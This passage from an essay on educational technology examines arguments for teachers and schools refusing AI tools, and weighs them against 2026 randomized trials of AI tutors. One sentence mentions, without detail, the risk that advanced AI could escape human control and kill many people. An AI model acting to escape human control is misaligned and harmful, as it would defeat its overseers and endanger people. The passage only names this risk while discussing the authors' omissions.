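They also claim that technology executives send their own children to schools with few devices and small classes, while everyone else will get AI tutors. Their source is a 2018 New York Times article, published four years before ChatGPT. Since then, some wealthy parents have chosen schools that teach with software. Alpha School, a private chain that started in Austin, Texas, charges about $40,000 a year there, and its students learn their core subjects from software for about two hours a day. Human teaching may still become a luxury, as the article predicts, but rich families are paying for both human teaching and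 software.

### Three tactics and a training session

The article recommends three tactics to teachers, which it calls Luddite praxis. The first is playfulness. The Luddites wrote satirical ballads, and the article encourages teachers to treat AI with the same irreverence, as Bender and Hanna do on their show. The second is to act in ways that suit the place, such as writing an op-ed for a local paper, demanding that parents have a say in what the district buys, or not using the AI grading tool. The third is to build networks, so that a teacher who objects knows she isn't the only one.

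Their main example is a compulsory training day on AI, where they suggest that teachers ask about environmental costs, profits, privacy and bias. Suppose a district has bought an essay grader and the company's representative tells a room of English teachers that it will save them five hours a week. A teacher could ask:

- how long the company keeps students' essays, and whether it trains its products on them;
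- who has checked the scores it gives to students who are still learning English, and what they found;
- what the district will do with the five hours, and whether class sizes will go up.

A representative may be able to point to the contract clause that covers the essays, but if not, the whole room sees that the district bought the product without asking. Either way, colleagues with the same doubts learn that someone shares them, which Logan and his co-authors think matters even if the district keeps the software. They also advise teachers to draw on whatever authority they have, for instance as veteran teachers or union members. A first-year teacher without job security takes a bigger risk by asking the same question, and the article offers her little except the quieter tactics.

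The article's questions cover energy, money, privacy and bias, but oddly not whether the product helps students learn. A teacher who wants to persuade her principal should probably start with that question, because a product that doesn't help would be hard to defend, and if it does help, she would know what the school gives up by refusing it.

The three recommend two networks. The Alliance for Refusing Generative Artificial Intelligence is an online group with a little over 300 members, and Civics of Technology runs book clubs, monthly talks and a summer conference. Chi Hack Night introduced Logan as a Civics of Technology board member, a role the article's author note doesn't mention. Both networks are very small compared with what they oppose. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, announced a $23 million academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic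 that aimed to train 400,000 teachers in AI over five years. Bender and Hanna spent part of their episode with Logan attacking the plan. Unions are the obvious way to turn scattered objections into contract terms, but this one had chosen to work with the companies.

The article also urges teachers to work with people who campaign against data centers. In a newsletter on LinkedIn, Logan has called for "critical AI education" that teaches civics across school subjects and includes resistance to data centers. It would also cover digital degrowth, the idea that schools and societies should deliberately use less digital technology.

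### A future that "has not arrived"

Near the end of the article, the three write that the future the vendors are selling "has not arrived" and perhaps never will. That judgment has aged badly with respect to the technology. By December 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The claim is easier to defend if it is about schools, because vendors promised a revolution in learning, and a program that can prove a theorem may still be unable to get a bored fourteen-year-old to finish an algebra worksheet.

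Justin Reich, whose book *Failure to Disrupt* the three cite, gives a reason to expect slow change. Reich drew on interviews with 120 teachers and students for a podcast from the Ryan Institute on Complexity, at Northwestern's business school. He found that schools tend to use new tools to continue old habits, and that the gains are usually modest and go mostly to affluent schools. His evidence is about how schools behave, so it applies however capable AI is.

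Some of Logan's advice, such as using ridicule, is effective against a product that fails in front of the class but not against one that does what was promised. Teachers who rely on ridicule may be unprepared for products that work. De-skilling becomes a bigger concern as AI improves, because districts have more reason to hand grading over to software that does it well.

The dangers Logan and his co-authors describe are surveillance, bias, lost skills, low-paid data work, and energy and water use. They do not mention the risk that advanced AI could escape human control or kill large numbers of people, which is the main concern of many AI safety researchers. Logan had come near the subject in 2024, when he cited Gebru and Torres on the beliefs of the industry's leaders, but he was criticizing the people who hold those beliefs and did not estimate how likely such a disaster is.

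### Reception

The article's most prominent notice was a favorable summary that NEPC published on April 7, 2026, for readers interested in education policy. NEPC quoted the passage on saved time at length but added no evidence about teachers' hours. Nichols is a fellow of the center, so the summary was not an independent review. The newsletter also recommended strategies "that worked for the Luddites", although the Luddites lost.

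Jaime Casap, formerly Google's education evangelist, made the opposite case in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an opinion piece published by EdSurge in October 2026. Casap compares the backlash against classroom AI to the fear that has led parents to refuse measles vaccines. Casap's example is New Mexico, which has been under a court order since 2018 to improve education for its most underserved students. In 2025 the state turned to Amira, a company whose AI software screens children's reading, and by July 2026 officials were defending it before legislators. Casap warns that a blanket ban would take help away from children who are learning to read.

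By comparing a reading screener to the measles vaccine, Casap assumes that the screener deserves similar confidence. Decades of research support the vaccine, and the screener needs its own evidence. But the screener is still a hard case for Logan. Listening to a child read aloud is skilled work, and a teacher learns from it much as she does from reading an essay. Listening to 25 children for five minutes each, however, takes more than two hours. If the teacher doesn't have that time, refusing the software may mean that nobody listens to some of the children.

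## The 2026 argument that schools may refuse technology

In 2020 Logan asked colleagues to refuse exam proctoring software. *Refusing Educational Technology*, which he wrote with Shah and seven other education researchers, defends refusal as an option for any technology a school might adopt, with generative AI as the main example. The journal *Educational Researcher* published it online on July 21, 2026.

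The lead author is Niral Shah of the University of Washington, and Logan is listed fifth of nine. The others are David Stroupe, Aman Yadav, Tess Bernhard, Elizabeth Dyer, Peng He, Christina Krist and Tingting Li. Between them they have degrees in computer science, engineering and other technical fields, and they study how generative AI affects teaching. They reject the view that edtech is entirely harmful. They make the argument jointly, so its claims cannot be attributed to Logan alone.

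### The trouble with critical optimism

The group begins with a century of failed predictions. In 1913 Thomas Edison claimed that silent films would soon replace books in schools, and in 1984 Seymour Papert, who promoted computers for children, thought the computer would "blow up the school". But classrooms changed very little. In work published in 2001, Larry Cuban and colleagues found no significant shift in how teachers taught at two Silicon Valley high schools. In 2012, struggling college mathematics students who took online courses meant to help them had lower pass rates than a control group. Some products also caused new kinds of harm. Software that monitors school devices has revealed students' sexual orientation without their permission and brought more students into contact with the police.

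Shah and colleagues then sort attitudes to edtech into two camps. The hopeful camp sees technology as a neutral tool, like a hammer, while the wary camp asks who benefits from it and who gets hurt. Most people belong partly to both. For example, Sam Altman has written that technological progress does not seem to guarantee more equality, and the writer Wendell Berry, who refused to buy a computer, said he only wanted to limit his involvement with harmful technology.

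The group uses the term "critical optimism" for an attempt to combine the two attitudes. Critical optimists accept that technology is not neutral and often does harm, but they expect the right safeguards to make it beneficial, especially for students from minority groups. The group's main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included the phrase "harnessing AI for good". Another is a university syllabus that said students who used chatbots were complicit in the theft of labor, then encouraged students to use them to produce better work in less time.

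The group complains that critical optimists do not act on their own analysis. It argues that if edtech has done so much harm, they should explain what is different now and be able to conclude that some technology does not belong in a school. Because critical optimists never seriously consider refusal, enthusiasts can treat even these critics as supporters. The group compares Biden's order with one that President Trump signed in 2025. Trump's order never mentions harm or inequity, but both encourage the spread of AI.

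That comparison is weaker than the group thinks, because two governments that want AI to spread can still write very different rules on privacy or testing. The group also names no company or school district that used a critic's hopes to justify a purchase, so the claim that critical optimism makes adoption easier to defend is plausible but unproven.

Some of the people it criticizes are connected to the group. The group cites two articles for the hope that critical teaching will lead young people to build fairer technology. One is the 2023 article on technoskepticism that Nichols co-wrote, and the other is by Vakil, who co-directs the center where Logan was a fellow. The group also cites Yadav, one of the nine, on "critical technological literacy", which it treats as one of critical optimism's safeguards. It still values critical teaching as a way to reduce harm, but no longer thinks it is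 enough.

The group would prefer schools to behave more like medicine, where researchers vet new cancer drugs and surgical techniques for years. This fits drugs better than surgery, since surgeons have often adopted new operations before anyone ran a trial. The group also does not mention that researchers can only test a drug by giving it to some patients, or that a regulator that takes too long to approve an effective drug harms the patients who go without it.

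### Who can refuse, and how

The group defines refusal as blocking a technology's entry to protect a place and its people when one can reasonably expect the technology to do more harm than good. This is not a universal "no" decided in advance. But the group also wants everyone to ask how much evidence it would take to convince them that refusal is no longer their best option, which sets a stricter standard for admitting technology. A school with no evidence either way has no grounds to refuse under the definition, but under the question it should refuse until someone produces the evidence. The group leans toward the stricter standard, since it recommends that schools start out wary of anything new.

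Teachers can practice what the group calls curricular refusal, teaching against a technology as well as about it. Students learn that they may choose not to use it, and they investigate why companies are keen to have it in schools. The group draws directly on *Teach Like a Luddite*, by Logan, Nichols and Garcia, and recommends their Luddite praxis. It also borrows "media quiteracy" from Good and Ciccone, who want students to learn by leaving a platform and thinking about its drawbacks.

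Bureaucratic refusal means sidestepping an order from above. A public school teacher told the group that her district required all teachers to attend a lesson-planning session sponsored by a generative AI company. She had no say in how the district spent its money. Instead, she joined other teachers and university researchers to find out whether the technology could help with a problem in their own teaching.

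Administrative refusal is for people with more power. A superintendent can run a small pilot before signing a long contract, and a school board can require independent, peer-reviewed research to support a company's claims. A district's technology director can check a product for likely harms and ask the community whether it wants the product.

All of this is sensible, but much of it does not meet the group's own definition of refusal. A superintendent who pilots a chatbot has allowed it into schools, and the teacher with the research project did not block any technology. Logan came closer to refusal in 2020, when he declined to support Proctorio. Some officials also came closer in the months before the paper appeared. NEPC (2026) reports that Utah passed a law in March banning edtech from kindergarten through third grade, and that the country's second-largest school district banned screens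 in April for children below second grade. The group writes that few people regard refusal as legitimate, but that was already changing in the case of young children.

### The case for building something better

One of the works the group associates with critical optimism, *Responsible Innovation in Designing AI for Education* by Penuel, Philip and colleagues (2026), appeared in the same journal. They are unenthusiastic about the products on sale. According to NEPC's *What Is Responsible Innovation and How Might It Improve AI-Enabled Edtech?* (2025), they object that software designed for efficiency removes the struggle that helps people learn and moves all students toward the same target at different speeds, each alone with a device. They want designers to consider what a tool might plausibly do, involve its users and others it affects throughout, and change course when those people object.

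Their example is CoBi, short for "community builder", which they developed in workshops with young people of color. The students first suggested an AI tool to keep everyone on task during group work. They did not mind it monitoring their classmates but strongly opposed being monitored themselves. In the end they chose a program that helps a group write its own rules for working together.

In a keynote with the same title as the article, Penuel (2025) called AI an "arrival technology", one that reaches schools before anyone has planned for it, and cited forecasts that private investment in educational AI would pass $26 billion by 2030. If that money will produce classroom AI anyway, it is better for students and teachers to influence the AI's purpose. Shah and colleagues also call generative AI an arrival technology, but conclude that caution and refusal are sensible.

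They respond to projects like CoBi by arguing that good ones stay small. They praise an effort to sustain the Māori language with machine learning, and another that helped Togo's government find the people who most needed aid during the pandemic. But they think companies want profits and governments want national security, so neither will let such projects reach the 50 million schoolchildren in the United States. Logan had admired Te Hiku Media partly because it stayed small.

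This does not really answer Penuel. If CoBi helps students in one school, it does so whether or not other schools use it, and the group discusses neither CoBi nor any other classroom tool that critical optimists have built. But the group has found a gap in their method. The workshop students rejected surveillance and the designers listened, yet the process still produced an app. People who meet to design an AI tool are unlikely to decide that the class doesn't need one. Penuel and his colleagues could make building nothing an option and keep everything else they recommend.

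### Inevitability and pilots

Shah and colleagues write that the spread of generative AI through society is "virtually impossible to stop", and then reject the "myth of technological inevitability". The two statements are compatible if the first is about society and the second is about schools, since a school can exclude a technology that is common elsewhere. But students do their homework outside school, so a school that refuses to buy a chatbot still has to deal with chatbots.

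The first statement is harder to reconcile with the argument about scale. If companies and governments are powerful enough to keep good AI projects small, they should be able to keep refusal small too. The group could reply that refusal takes only a school board vote and no capital, but a board could also vote for a locally built tool.

The group's position is also close to its opponents' because it allows pilots and useful cases. A critical optimist who tries a product in two schools, listens to parents and drops it when it fails has done much of what the group recommends to superintendents. The two sides still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The group wants the company to produce independent evidence before the district signs a contract, whereas districts often sign first and leave critics to prove harm later. The group is right about this, especially for long contracts, but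 it means much of the dispute depends on whether the products work.

### Trials of AI tutors

The group says that research so far "does not offer consistent evidence" that generative AI helps students learn. It cites a 2026 review by Stanford SCALE, a research initiative on AI in education, along with several studies that found harm. In one of those studies, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4 to high school students practicing mathematics. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that students with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on later exams taken without it, but that a version limited to tutoring avoided this harm. Shah and colleagues mention only the harm, although the tutoring version is the kind of safeguard that critical optimists have in mind.

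Much of the best evidence came out in 2026, some of it after the paper was published. The most encouraging school trial is Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which Google DeepMind announced in June. It enrolled 1,763 students at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Gemini's tutoring mode in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Those classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a median student to about the 60th percentile.

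The random assignment makes it likely that the program caused the gain, and an outside firm scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial also cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of everything that came with it. Students in the Gemini classes worked in pairs on tablets or computers, their teachers planned lessons around the tool, and each school had a monitor to charge and fix the devices. Google helped run the trial of its own product. According to the report, stronger students gained most, and a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, which supports Shah and colleagues' worry about inequity.

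Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the chatbot tutor from Khan Academy, after Logan had accused the company's founder of recycling old promises. In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial mathematics sessions, while the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with different software. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier experiments with mathematics software that had no chatbot generally found gains of 0.05 to 0.20, so edtech's record is a little better than the group suggests in its history of it.

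This trial can't isolate the chatbot's effect either, because the treated grades received it as part of a package. But Oreopoulos and Low had message records, which showed that students hardly used the tutor. The median student wrote to it on a third of the days they practiced, and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers a figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That figure is fair to quote for the program, but it is little evidence about the chatbot, which Khan had called a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat.

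In October, Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and eight colleagues reported a randomized trial of AI tutoring built into university courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) lists this trial among the major studies with negative results, and notes that the researchers in those studies decided how everyone would use AI. Random assignment can show that a tutor lowered average performance, but not why it did.

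Li and colleagues got the opposite result a month later, in a trial where instructors designed their own AI tools, such as coaches that ask questions or simulated clients for students to interview. They compared classes that used the tools immediately with classes that waited a term, and measured learning with exams that students took without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' control over the tools. They may be right, but no class in the trial got a standard tool for comparison, and the instructors had volunteered and received technical help. If control is the reason, the result fits Penuel's position just as well as it fits Logan's account of the Luddites, who he says cared about who controlled a machine.

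The group is therefore right that the evidence is inconsistent, but that is a poor reason to expect harm from every tutor. The larger gains came where teachers built the tool into their lessons, which may help explain the difference. In an exception to this pattern, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who studied a new topic with an ordinary chatbot scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and kept the gain a week later.

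AI for teachers can also hurt students. FutureEd describes a randomized trial in which students felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant, and students of the weaker teachers scored lower on final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that teachers relied on the assistant too much. This result is closer to Logan's worry about de-skilling than anything in the tutoring trials.

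### What refusal would cost

Shah and colleagues list a reprimand or a lost job as the consequences of refusal, and these fall on the person who refuses. If an AI tutor works, students also lose its benefits. In Tennessee, a school could probably drop the chatbot, keep the practice exercises and lose almost nothing. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, a school that refused Gemini might give up a substantial gain with nothing to replace it.

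Human tutors are the obvious alternative, but intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student each year, while the Tennessee program cost about $15. In *StudentBench* (2026), people randomly assigned to AI or human tutors for the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, made equivalent gains. But people preparing for the GRE have usually chosen to study, unlike twelve-year-olds in a remedial class. Refusal probably does the most harm to motivated students who have no other help and the least to those who would have ignored the chatbot.

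None of the tutoring trials compares those gains with the loss of privacy or the electricity the systems use, so a school could accept that a tutor works and still refuse it. The school would then have to tell parents what their children were giving up. A refusal based on expected harm also needs a review date, because a good trial can change that expectation. A board that turned down a tutor this year could promise to reconsider once two independent trials had tested it on students like its own.
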